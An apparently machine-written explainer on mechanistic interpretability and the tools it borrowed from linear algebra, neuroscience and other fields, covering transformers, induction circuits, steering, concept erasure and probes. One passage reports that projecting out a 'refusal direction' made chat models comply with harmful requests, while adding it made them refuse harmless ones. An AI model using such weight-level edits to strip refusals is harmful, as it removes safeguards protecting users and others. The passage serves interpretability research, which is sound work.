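# Mechanistic interpretability as a borrowed toolkit: what it took from linear algebra, neuroscience, reverse engineering and other fields

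## What is inside a language model, and what does "mechanistic" mean?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does by examining the numbers inside it and how they interact. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings. Training gradually changes these settings until the network's outputs are close to what its developers want. The developers choose the data and the training procedure, but nobody writes down the method the finished network uses to reach an answer, and the developers generally cannot state it. Interpretability researchers try to recover that method, using tools taken mostly from older subjects, including linear algebra, neuroscience, causal inference and the reverse engineering of software. It is an open question whether mechanistic interpretability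 is a discipline of its own or a toolkit.

Mechanistic interpretability researchers mainly study the transformer, the type of neural network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Readers need some knowledge of its parts to understand the borrowed tools.

### How a transformer predicts the next word

A transformer language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses the example "Mr Dursley was thin and bold. Mr D". Readers will expect the "D" to continue as "Dursley", and a working model predicts the same continuation using only arithmetic.

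Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. "Dursley" is split into "D", "urs" and "ley", so the model's task is to put "urs" after the final "D". The model then looks up each token in a table called the embedding matrix, which holds one vector (a list of numbers) for every token in the vocabulary. Each vector has hundreds of numbers in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Both occurrences of "D" start with the same vector, but the model also receives information about each token's position.

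From this point on, every token has a running vector of its own, the residual stream, which passes through a stack of layers. GPT-3, a large language model of 2020, has 96 of them. Each layer contains an attention part and a feed-forward part, and each part adds its result to the stream:

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

Here $h_i^{l}$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{l}$ is the attention output and $f_i^{l}$ is the feed-forward output. Because layers only add, the final vector is the original embedding plus every layer's outputs, and a researcher can ask how much each part contributed. The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that makes these contributions harder to calculate. A layer can remove earlier content only by adding the negative of that content. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*,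 report hints that some components do this.

Attention moves information between positions. An attention part contains several heads that run side by side. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones:

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(W_Q h_i)\cdot(W_K h_j)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V h_j$$

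The dot product of a query and a key gives a score, which is high when the two vectors point the same way. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head takes the weighted average of the values, multiplies it by a fourth matrix and adds the result to the stream at the current position. In the Dursley text, the vector for the final "D" starts with no information about what followed the first "D", and only attention can bring that information over.

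The feed-forward part works on each position separately. It computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$. The first matrix, $W_1$, expands the vector $h$, typically to four times its length. A simple function $\sigma$ then acts on each number. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The second matrix, $W_2$, shrinks the result back to the width of the stream. Researchers associate this part with transforming features and retrieving facts. It has also been the harder part to explain, so Elhage and colleagues left it out of most of their 2021 analysis.

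After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix, the unembedding. This gives a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. If the model predicts well, "urs" has one of the highest probabilities.

Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and is the only way layers exchange information. A head often works with 64 or 128 numbers at a time, so different heads can use separate, small portions of the stream. *Talking Heads*, a 2024 study of two language models, later supported this picture with experiments. It found that components write features into small subspaces that later layers read, including one in GPT-2 with only three dimensions.

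### Weights, activations and the limits of access

The matrices in this account hold the network's weights, which after training are the same for every text. The activations are the numbers the network computes for one particular text, such as the vectors in the residual stream and the outputs of the heads. Changing "bold" to "bald" in the Dursley text changes the activations at that word and after it, but not the weights.

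Anyone with a copy of the model can record and change all of these numbers, though that access is far from enough to explain how the model works. Neuroscientists have no comparable access to brains. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) count the freedom to intervene as a major advantage of studying networks over studying brains.

Language models are hard to understand partly because they contain so many numbers. Elhage and colleagues studied nearly the simplest transformer that still has attention, with one attention layer and no feed-forward layers. They showed that its weights can be rewritten as tables that relate tokens directly to tokens, which makes clear what each number does. But with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one such table for one attention head has about 2.5 billion entries. They could learn some things from the tables, such as that a head that makes both "keep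 … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also favour the mistaken "keep … in bay". But they compared their understanding of the whole model to knowing how to query a large database whose contents nobody can hold in mind. A modern model has many layers, and the tables for later layers depend on what earlier layers did.

A single number in the residual stream may mean nothing. If one rotated the whole vector space and adjusted every matrix that touches it to compensate, the model would behave exactly the same even though all the numbers in the stream would be different. There is therefore no particular reason to expect the three-hundredth entry of a residual vector to stand for anything. Neurons in the feed-forward part are better candidates, since the function $\sigma$ acts on each of them individually, but the weights between neurons remain opaque until one knows what the neurons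 respond to. *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* (Olah, 2023) gives an example from an image classifier, in which the weights connecting two units form a small grid of numbers that is uninformative on its own. Once researchers had established that the first unit responds to a dog's head facing right and the second to a dog's head joined to a neck, they could see that the weights make the first unit excite the second when the head is on the correct side of the neck.

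### Neurons, features and circuits

**Neuron.** In a transformer, a neuron is one of the numbers in the widened middle of a feed-forward part. In an image model, it is a unit that applies the same test at every position in the picture. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curved lines with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each responds most strongly to one orientation, and together they cover all orientations. The evidence for calling them curve detectors is unusually good. Among other tests, the researchers set a replacement's weights by hand, following their account of how the detection works, and it behaved much like the original.

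A **feature** is a property that the network represents internally. In an example from Rai and colleagues, a language model given the token "dog" may represent "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". A feature often corresponds to a direction in activation space, which is a particular mixture of many neurons or of many entries in the residual stream, rather than to a single neuron.

Researchers have not agreed on a stricter definition of a feature. Rai and colleagues require that a human could understand the property. In his 2023 talk, Olah resisted including humans in the definition. He thought of a feature as something like a basic unit of the network's computation, but admitted he did not know how to define that properly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a large survey of the field, adds a causal condition that a feature's activity must both predict the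 presence of a concept and affect what the model does with that concept. A pattern that merely accompanies dogs in the training data could therefore meet Rai and colleagues' definition but fail the survey's.

A **polysemantic neuron** responds to several apparently unrelated things. Neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues ruled out a subtle shared property by generating images that strongly excite the neuron, which contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as distinct elements. Such neurons make weights much harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships. A leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap.

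**Circuit.** A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable piece of the computation. Olah and colleagues defined it in terms of features and the weights between them. Later researchers, working on transformers, also admitted whole heads and layers as parts. The best-known example is the induction circuit, which Elhage and colleagues found in small models and which can complete the Dursley text. It needs two heads in successive layers:

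1. At the token "urs", a head in the earlier layer attends to the token just before it and adds to the stream the information that this token was "D".
2. At the final "D", a head in the later layer, the induction head, forms a query that matches keys carrying the information "the previous token was D". Most of its attention therefore goes to "urs".
3. The induction head copies the identity of "urs" into the stream at the final position, which raises the logit for "urs".

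The later head depends on what the earlier one has written, so such heads appear only in models with at least two attention layers. Even in this simple case, the two heads are only part of the route from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that a complete account would also explain how the model recognises that the text contains a repeating pattern, and how attending to the earlier occurrence leads to a prediction.

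### Where the name came from

Chris Olah, a researcher then at OpenAI and later at Anthropic, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability". The term's public history begins in March 2020 with *Zoom In*, the first in a series of articles on circuits in image models. The word "mechanistic" appears there in a closing note on who did what, which records that Olah had been trying since 2018 to understand the "mechanistic implementations" of neurons in terms of their weights.

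Olah has since confirmed more than once that he wanted to set this work apart from saliency maps, then the dominant way of explaining image classifiers. A saliency map is a heat map laid over the picture, showing how much the score for, say, "dog" would change if each pixel changed slightly. It may show that the pixels around the snout matter, but not whether the network has a unit for snouts, how it combines that unit with units for ears and fur, or at which layer a dog's head emerges. By 2020, as Barez and colleagues recount, researchers had also found that some saliency methods are insensitive to the model's parameters, a serious defect in an explanation of that model, while others respond to changes in the input that have no effect on the model. The contrast has since faded somewhat, because researchers who call their work mechanistic now also apply gradient-based attribution to the inside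 of networks.

Researchers first defined the term explicitly when they moved to language models. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues described the aim as reverse engineering a transformer's computations, much as a programmer might try to turn a complicated binary, the file of machine instructions a computer runs, back into readable source code. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* extended the comparison by matching a network's parameters to the binary. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), by Bereska and Gavves, describes the most ambitious version of the goal, a complete specification of a network's computation, possibly as explicit as pseudocode. Nobody has come close to this for a large model, and Elhage and colleagues called their steps very preliminary.

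Researchers use "mechanistic" more loosely than any of these statements suggests, and Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four current senses of the word. Barez and colleagues apply a fairly strict test, which requires a study to examine the model's internals and support its claims by intervening on them. A classifier that reads a property from the activations would not qualify by itself, but it would begin to if someone altered the activations along the direction it had found and the model's behaviour changed as predicted.

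Many of the methods are older than the name. Jeffrey Elman applied principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main directions of variation in data, to the internal states of a small language network in 1991. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers now use to extract features by the million, descend from work on sparse coding in the 1990s. Steering a model by adding a vector to its activations has a precedent in the arithmetic on word vectors that became popular around 2013. The main borrowings come from eight fields:

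| Field | What it lent | Question that the tool answers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear algebra | Directions, projections, ways of splitting a matrix into simpler parts | Along which direction does the network represent a property, and which later parts read it? |
| Neuroscience | Recording responses to chosen stimuli; lesions | What makes this neuron respond, and what can the network no longer do without it? |
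| Signal processing | Sparse coding and dictionary learning | Which few features, out of a large dictionary, add up to this activation? |
| Software reverse engineering | Recovering a program's logic from its binary | Which algorithm do the weights carry out? |
| Causal inference | Interventions and mediation analysis | Does this component help to cause the output, or does it only vary along with it? |
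| Statistics | Simple classifiers; influence functions | Can one read a given property from the activations? Which training examples shaped a behaviour? |
| Physics | The study of phase transitions | Does an ability emerge gradually or abruptly during training? |
| Psychology | Experiments with controlled stimuli | Which difference in the input changes the behaviour? |

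## What did interpretability take from linear algebra?

Linear algebra studies vectors and the matrices that transform them. Transformers consist largely of both, so researchers could apply the standard operations of linear algebra without changing them. But they had to add an assumption about meaning, the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a property such as sentiment corresponds to a direction in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the hypothesis's popularity to a 2022 paper on superposition by Elhage and colleagues. The survey counts two new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

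### Arithmetic on words

The idea goes back to word vectors. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced word2vec, two networks that learn one vector per word. One averages the vectors of the surrounding words to predict a missing word, and the other predicts a word's neighbours from the word itself. Neither has the non-linear hidden layer of earlier neural language models, and training on 1.6 billion words took less than a day.

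The vectors supported a kind of arithmetic that Mikolov, Yih and Zweig had already noticed in an earlier network. The vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is closest to the vector for "queen". The step from "man" to "woman" is therefore roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen", and that shared step is a direction for gender. Mikolov and colleagues tested the arithmetic on 8,869 questions about meaning (Athens is to Greece as Oslo is to what?) and 10,675 about grammar. The neighbour-predicting network answered 55% of the meaning questions and 59% of the grammar questions correctly, compared with 9% and 36% for an older recurrent network trained on the same data.

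When the researchers searched for the nearest word, they left out the three words in the question. If those words are allowed, the answer is usually one of them. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, pointed out that leaving them out lets the method succeed without any consistent offset. "Scream" and "screaming" have similar vectors, so once "scream" is excluded, any small offset may well lead to "screaming". *Deconstructing Word Embeddings* (2019) cites Linzen's result for plural nouns, where picking the nearest neighbour gave 70% accuracy and the offset method improved on this by only 10%. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, concluded that the offsets of different pairs are not similar enough to support the arithmetic.

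Results also depended on which relations the test contained. Lee and colleagues cite a drop in accuracy from 75% to below 30% for GloVe, another set of word vectors, on a larger analogy test. According to *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), accuracy falls as the words in a pair become less similar. The king and queen example therefore overstates how regular word vectors are. Later researchers also faced a practical problem, since a method that uses a direction may succeed because of where the vectors already were.

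### One direction, four operations

A toy example shows how researchers use a direction. Suppose a network's residual stream had only three numbers, and a researcher recorded it at the end of many film reviews. The recordings average (3, 1, 2) for positive reviews and (1, 1, 0) for negative ones.

**Finding the direction.** The researcher subtracts one average from the other:

$$\delta = (3,1,2) - (1,1,0) = (2,0,2)$$

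This is the difference-of-means method, which needs no training. Anything that is the same on average in both groups cancels out, as the middle number does here. Other differences between the groups remain, so if the positive reviews were also longer, the direction would mix sentiment with length.

**Measuring.** Dividing $\delta$ by its length, $\sqrt{8}$, gives the unit direction $\hat d = (0.71, 0, 0.71)$. The dot product of an activation with $\hat d$ measures how far the activation lies along that direction. A new review with activation (2, 5, 1) scores 2.12, halfway between the positive average's 3.54 and the negative average's 0.71. The 5 doesn't affect the score because the second component of $\hat d$ is 0. Researchers can also fit the direction to labelled examples, which gives a probe.

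**Erasing.** To remove the property, the researcher subtracts the part of the activation that lies along the direction:

$$h - (h\cdot \hat d)\,\hat d = (2,5,1) - (1.5,0,1.5) = (0.5,\,5,\,-0.5)$$

The new score is zero. The same operation moves both class averages to (0.5, 1, −0.5). Belrose and colleagues proved in 2023 that equal averages are necessary and sufficient for erasure against linear classifiers, meaning that no linear classifier fitted with a standard convex loss can beat one that ignores the activation.

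Plain projection often changes more than it has to. LEACE, the method Belrose and colleagues built on their proof, makes the smallest change, in mean squared distance, that equalises the averages. For two classes it amounts to

$$h' = h - \delta\,\frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how the activations spread and which numbers vary together. LEACE still moves activations along $\delta$, but it uses the covariance to work out how far. If the two classes are equally common and spread out equally in all directions, it leaves (2, 5, 1) alone, because that review was already at the midpoint, and moves both class averages to (2, 1, 1). The guarantee covers linear classifiers only. If positive reviews cluster tightly around the shared average while negative ones scatter widely,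 a non-linear classifier can still tell them apart, and so might the network's own later layers.

**Steering.** Adding the direction pushes the network towards the property. Here (2, 5, 1) + (2, 0, 2) = (4, 5, 3), which scores 4.95. That is well above the average positive review, because the added vector covers the full distance from the average negative review to the average positive one, and this review started halfway. Half the vector would have brought it to the positive average. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, "great" with unembedding vector (1, 0, 1) and "film" with (0, 1, 0). Steering raises the logit of "great" from 3 to 7 and leaves that of "film" at 5, so the probability of "great" rises from 12% to 88%.

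Researchers have no common convention for setting the strength of a steering vector. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, compare two popular steering methods. Contrastive Activation Addition scales the vectors for different behaviours to the same length within each layer, but it does not equalise lengths across layers, even though activations grow longer as they pass through the network. Activation Addition does not rescale its vectors, so their lengths depend on the sampled activations. A strength of 2 can therefore change activations by different amounts in the two methods.

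The best-known use of these operations is in studying refusal. Arditi and colleagues (2024) took the difference between a chat model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Adding this vector to the activations made models refuse harmless requests, and projecting it out made them comply with harmful ones. Arditi and colleagues concluded that a single direction mediates refusal. Yao and colleagues accept both results but think the conclusion goes further than either result supports. The effect of adding the vector depends on its length, but the effect of projecting it out does not, so the experiments test somewhat different claims about it. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) have since described cones of refusal directions, which also counts against there being just one.

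### Tools for reading the weights

Linear algebra also helps with weights, which a researcher can examine without running any text. An attention head has four matrices, but Elhage and colleagues showed in 2021 that they act only in pairs:

$$(W_Q h_i)\cdot(W_K h_j) = h_i^{\top}\,(W_Q^{\top}W_K)\,h_j, \qquad W_O(W_V h_j) = (W_O W_V)\,h_j$$

The query-key matrix $W_Q^{\top}W_K$ determines where an attention head attends, and the output-value matrix $W_O W_V$ determines what it copies from there. A head may attend strongly to a word yet copy very little from it. In the smallest version of GPT-2, each combined matrix has 768 rows and 768 columns, or about 590,000 entries. But each head's queries, keys and values contain only 64 numbers, so each matrix has a rank of at most 64. This means that at most 64 independent directions in the input affect the result, and the rest have no effect.

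Singular value decomposition finds a set of such directions. It rewrites any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W = \sum_k s_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}$$

Each piece measures its input along $v_k$, multiplies the result by the gain $s_k$ and writes it out along $u_k$. Suppose a head in the toy network has an output-value matrix with the middle row (1.41, 0, 1.41) and zeros elsewhere. Its decomposition has one piece, which measures along the sentiment direction (0.71, 0, 0.71), writes along (0, 1, 0) and has a gain of 2. When this head attends to the review at (2, 5, 1), it adds (0, 4.24, 0) to the stream, so the middle number increases by twice the review's sentiment score. *Talking Heads* applied the same decomposition to real heads and could predict from the weights alone which heads in different layers interact.

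The method always returns perpendicular directions. If a head reads two features whose directions overlap, as expected under the superposition hypothesis, the method cannot recover both and may return two mixtures of them. It also ranks the pieces by gain, so a high-gain piece may come first even if the direction it reads rarely occurs in real text.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. It applies the final normalisation and unembedding directly after any earlier layer, skipping the remaining layers. This gives a list of probable next tokens for every layer. At the final "D" of the Dursley text, a researcher would hope to see "urs" climb the list at the layer where an induction head copies it in.

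Applying the unembedding to a middle layer is reasonable because layers add to a shared stream, so whatever pushes up the logit for "urs" in layer 10 is still there at the end unless a later layer cancels it. But a middle layer may also hold information in directions that later layers have yet to convert into predictions. The unembedding doesn't pick up those directions, so the logit lens may return nonsense. Barez and colleagues describe two successors. The tuned lens learns a separate correction for each layer, but the correction may supply some of the answer itself. The Jacobian lens uses derivatives.

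### When are two vectors similar?

In the film-review example, the same vector served to measure sentiment and to change it. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, showed that in general these jobs need two different vectors. They analysed the last step of a language model, where the probability of word $y$ after context $x$ is proportional to $\exp(\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y))$. Here $\lambda(x)$ is the final activation and $\gamma(y)$ is the word's unembedding vector. If one compares two words, the normalising constant cancels:

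$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen}\mid x)}{P(\text{king}\mid x)} = \lambda(x)\cdot\big(\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king})\big)$$

The difference between the two word vectors therefore measures how strongly the context favours "queen". Park and colleagues say gender has a linear representation if all such differences (woman minus man, queen minus king) point the same way.

A steering vector must also leave unrelated concepts unchanged. Adding a vector $v$ to $\lambda(x)$ changes the log-odds by the dot product of $v$ with the word difference. To change gender but not language, $v$ must have a positive dot product with the gender difference and a dot product of zero with the English–French difference. Its dot product must also be zero with the difference for every other concept that can vary independently of gender. The gender difference itself meets these conditions only if it is perpendicular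 to all those other differences.

Park and colleagues solved this by changing what "perpendicular" means. An inner product is a rule for computing lengths and angles from coordinates, and the ordinary dot product is one of many. They chose the causal inner product, under which concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular. They estimated it from the covariance of the word vectors. Multiplying a measuring vector by the inverse of that covariance gives the matching steering vector. LEACE makes a similar correction when it calculates how far to move an activation.

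They tested this on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model. For 26 of 27 concepts, matching word pairs lined up with a common direction much better than random pairs. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. A direction computed from French and Spanish word pairs separated French from Spanish passages on Wikipedia, while the gender direction did not. Steering also worked as predicted. After "Long live the", adding the gender vector made "queen" the most likely next word and eventually pushed "king" out of the top five.

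The reported right angles are weaker evidence than they look, because almost any two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. A typical cosine between random directions is about 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions, the width of that LLaMA-2 model. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the theory to more than 900 concepts, including ones with no natural opposite, such as being an animal. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of both papers on the forum LessWrong, argues that the geometry they report appears almost everywhere, including where the theory gives no reason to expect it. This criticism does not affect the steering results. But those results apply only to the last layer, whereas Lee and colleagues find that experiments usually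 report the clearest linear structure and the most effective steering in the middle layers.

Park and colleagues needed a new inner product because training does not supply one. The model's output depends only on the products $\lambda\cdot\gamma$. Stretching the space of activations therefore leaves the output unchanged, as the rotation described earlier did, provided the measuring vectors shrink to compensate. If we double the third coordinate in the toy example, the steering vector (2, 0, 2) becomes (2, 0, 4), and the measuring vector has to become (2, 0, 1) to give the same readings. These two vectors were identical before the stretch, and now their cosine is 0.8. Another steering direction, (1, 0, −1), was perpendicular to the first, and after the stretch their cosine is −0.6.

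Yao and colleagues worked out which common quantities survive which changes of coordinates:

| Change of coordinates | What stays the same | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map | Exact rank; the space that a set of vectors spans | Cosines, lengths |
| Rotation and uniform rescaling | Also cosines between directions, and the main directions of variation | Lengths, steering strength |
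| Rotation only | Also lengths, distances and steering strength | The individual coordinates |

This problem is severe inside an attention head. Multiplying one coordinate of every query by 10 and dividing the same coordinate of every key by 10 leaves all the attention scores unchanged, but it can change the cosine similarity between keys. For example, two keys at (3, 1) and (3, −1) move to (0.3, 1) and (0.3, −1), and their cosine similarity falls from 0.8 to −0.83. Yao and colleagues apply this to KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity. They do not dispute that KeyDiff works well in practice, but they argue that these cosines cannot explain the function a model computes, because two versions of a model that compute the same function could discard different tokens. The same rescaling does not change the residual stream, so this objection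 does not apply to cosines between directions there.

Yao and colleagues accept that the geometry of one trained model's weights is a fact about that model, but they want researchers to check that it recurs across training runs before claiming anything more general. That seems fair, since many published arguments use high cosine similarity as evidence that two vectors represent the same thing.

### Features that curve

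Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent all features as directions, from a weak version, that they represent some features this way. The strong version is false. Engels and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B each arrange the days of the week in one circle and the months of the year in another.

Steering by adding a fixed vector fails when features lie on a circle. For example, if the days of the week are spaced equally in order around a circle of radius 1, they are 51.4 degrees apart. With Monday at (1, 0), the vector from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding that vector to Friday, at (−0.90, −0.43), gives (−1.28, 0.35), which is closest to Thursday rather than Saturday. A rotation by 51.4 degrees does move each day to the next. Rotation is a matrix multiplication, so linear algebra can still describe the circle,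 although no single direction can. Measuring the day is easier than steering it, because each day scores higher than the other six along its own direction from the centre, so a linear classifier can identify it.

Lee and colleagues list other shapes, including spirals for numbers in two-digit addition and concentric layers for token positions in a recurrent network. In 2025, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how a Claude model decides where to break lines in text of fixed width, which requires counting the characters in the current line. They found that the model represents this count along a curve that bends through several dimensions. Attention heads use their query-key matrices to rotate this curve relative to a similar one for the line width, so that the two curves align when the line is nearly full.

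Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, has made such shapes central to its research in 2026. Its chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, argued in an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that curved geometry generalises the linear hypothesis rather than refuting it. He thinks the part worth defending is that features can be read off linearly. He rejects the picture of a network as a collection of perpendicular one-dimensional concepts, and thinks of it as a sparse mixture of small subspaces, each with its own shape. Goodfire therefore steers along the curve. A straight line from Monday to Friday passes close to the centre of the circle, where there is no day. Halfway along it, in the coordinates above, the distance from the centre is 0.22 instead of 1.

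Balsam uses curvature to explain a familiar problem in an earlier Goodfire demonstration, where weak steering did nothing and strong steering produced gibberish. Curvature may well be part of the reason, but it can't be inferred from the gibberish alone, because steering along a straight direction can also overshoot, as it did when the film review landed at 4.95. The generalised hypothesis is also weaker than the original. The weekday example satisfies it completely, yet adding a vector still gives the wrong day, so showing that a feature is linearly readable doesn't show that adding a vector will steer it correctly.

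When a feature appears curved, researchers may also be looking for the wrong feature. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear classifiers that used its activations to predict whether a square held a black or a white piece were only 62–75% accurate. Accuracy rose to 99% when the classifiers instead predicted whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Someone who had tested only for colour might have concluded that the network represents the board non-linearly.

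For this reason, Lee and colleagues want researchers to name the model, layer, feature and data in every claim of linearity, and to say whether they have shown that the information is readable or that the network uses it. It remains unclear why some features are linear and others are not. One clue comes from Merullo and colleagues (2025), who looked for a linear map from a subject to a related object in GPT-J and OLMo 7B. They found one for relations whose members often appear together in the training data, such as countries and their capitals, but none for rarer pairings, such as companies and their chief executives.

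## What did it take from neuroscience?

Researchers can use linear algebra to work with a direction, but they need experiments to establish what it stands for. Neuroscientists have designed such experiments for decades. They record from a cell while varying the stimulus, decode what a person is seeing from a brain scan, silence or destroy a region to see what fails, and compare activity patterns between brains. Interpretability researchers have adopted all four methods.

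| In the laboratory | In a network | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Recording one cell and searching for its preferred stimulus | Neuron inspection and feature visualisation | Gradients can construct the stimulus, so nobody has to guess it |
| Decoding a stimulus from brain activity | Probing | The classifier reads exact activations and can train on far more examples |
| Lesions and temporary silencing | Ablation | Researchers can undo the damage exactly, but the network has no time to recover |
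| Representational similarity analysis | Comparing layers and models | The data contain no measurement noise |

Researchers can record everything in a neural network, and the same input gives the same activations each time, apart from rounding, so they don't need to average over repeated trials. They can also delete a component, observe the result and put the component back. Brain experiments often lack even a record of what the intervention did. Watkins de Jong (2023) notes that optogenetic manipulations, which control neurons with light, usually come without recordings, and that when recordings are made, they often don't extend beyond the illuminated site.

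*Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) points out that researchers have mapped all the neurons and connections of the worm *C. elegans*, but that the map alone did not explain how the worm's nervous system produces its behaviour. The paper recommends using the three levels of analysis proposed by the neuroscientist David Marr: the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses and the parts that carry out the algorithm. For a cash register, the problem is adding numbers, the algorithm may involve carrying decimal digits, and the parts may be gears or chips. The paper argues that interpretability researchers have mostly studied the parts, have made a start on algorithms and have neglected the problems that networks solve.

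### Preferred stimuli

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, trace the study of selective neurons back to work around 1970 on face cells and "gnostic" cells, which neuroscientists proposed to explain how the brain represents objects. The simplest equivalent in an artificial neural network is to run a large collection of images or texts through the model and list the ones that activate a neuron most.

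Feature visualisation goes further and builds an image for the neuron. It starts from random noise, computes how the neuron's activation $a$ would change if each pixel changed slightly, and moves all the pixels a small step in the direction that raises it:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,\nabla_x\big[a(x_t) - R(x_t)\big]$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $R$ is a penalty on unnatural images, without which the result often looks like static. For a neuron in the first layer that computes $w\cdot x$, the gradient is $w$, so the procedure just draws the neuron's weights. It is more useful for later neurons, whose weights are hard to interpret on their own. Physiologists have no such gradient for a living cell and must choose which stimuli to try. The method works poorly on language models because tokens are discrete and can't be changed slightly, so researchers rely mostly on lists of texts that strongly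 activate a neuron.

The resulting image may be unlike anything the network normally processes. Hu and colleagues cite work by Geirhos and colleagues (2024) as evidence that feature visualisations can show compelling structure that is only weakly connected to the computation they are meant to explain. Lists of real examples avoid that problem, but they usually include only the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, and the neuron may do something different when it is weakly active.

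A common measure of selectivity compares a neuron's average activation on its favourite class, $\mu_{\max}$, with its average on everything else, $\mu_{\text{rest}}$:

$$\text{selectivity index} = \frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

A neuron whose activation averages 9 on images of dogs and 1 on other images has a selectivity score of 0.8, but the network may not need it to recognise dogs. According to Hu and colleagues, Morcos and colleagues found in 2018 that selectivity is sometimes a poor guide to a unit's importance for the task. In 2020, however, Bau and colleagues found interpretable units that changed the model's behaviour when manipulated. Researchers therefore have to intervene on each selective neuron to test whether the network needs it.

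### Probes and control tasks

Neuroscientists decode a brain scan by training a classifier to predict, say, whether the person was looking at a face or a house. A probe does the same with a network's activations:

1. Run the model on labelled text and save the activation vector for every word.
2. Train a small classifier to predict the label from the vector, leaving the model's own weights unchanged.
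3. Measure the classifier's accuracy on new text.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for parts of speech. They trained a linear probe on ELMo's first layer, using about 40,000 sentences in which each word had one of 45 tags, and it reached 97.2% accuracy. ELMo might represent parts of speech, but the probe could also have used ELMo's vectors to recognise individual words and learned the usual tag for each.

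To tell these explanations apart, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag. "Dog" might become a preposition, and it would then keep that tag in every sentence. Knowledge of English grammar is no help with this control task. A probe can succeed only by identifying the word and remembering its arbitrary tag. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity, which is a different quantity from the selectivity of a neuron:

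$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}$$

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large non-linear probe gained only 0.1 points on the real task and was far better at memorising. Dropout, which randomly disables units during training, was then the most popular way to restrain probes. It did not reliably help, but shrinking the hidden layer did. A second task was to predict which other word each word depends on grammatically. Its control version randomly attached each word to itself, the first word of the sentence or the last. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real dependencies and 93.0% on the random ones.

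Selectivity also depends on which activations the probe reads. Probes on ELMo's second layer were slightly less accurate at tagging parts of speech than probes on the first (96.6% against 97.2%), but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present, which helps a probe predict both real and random tags.

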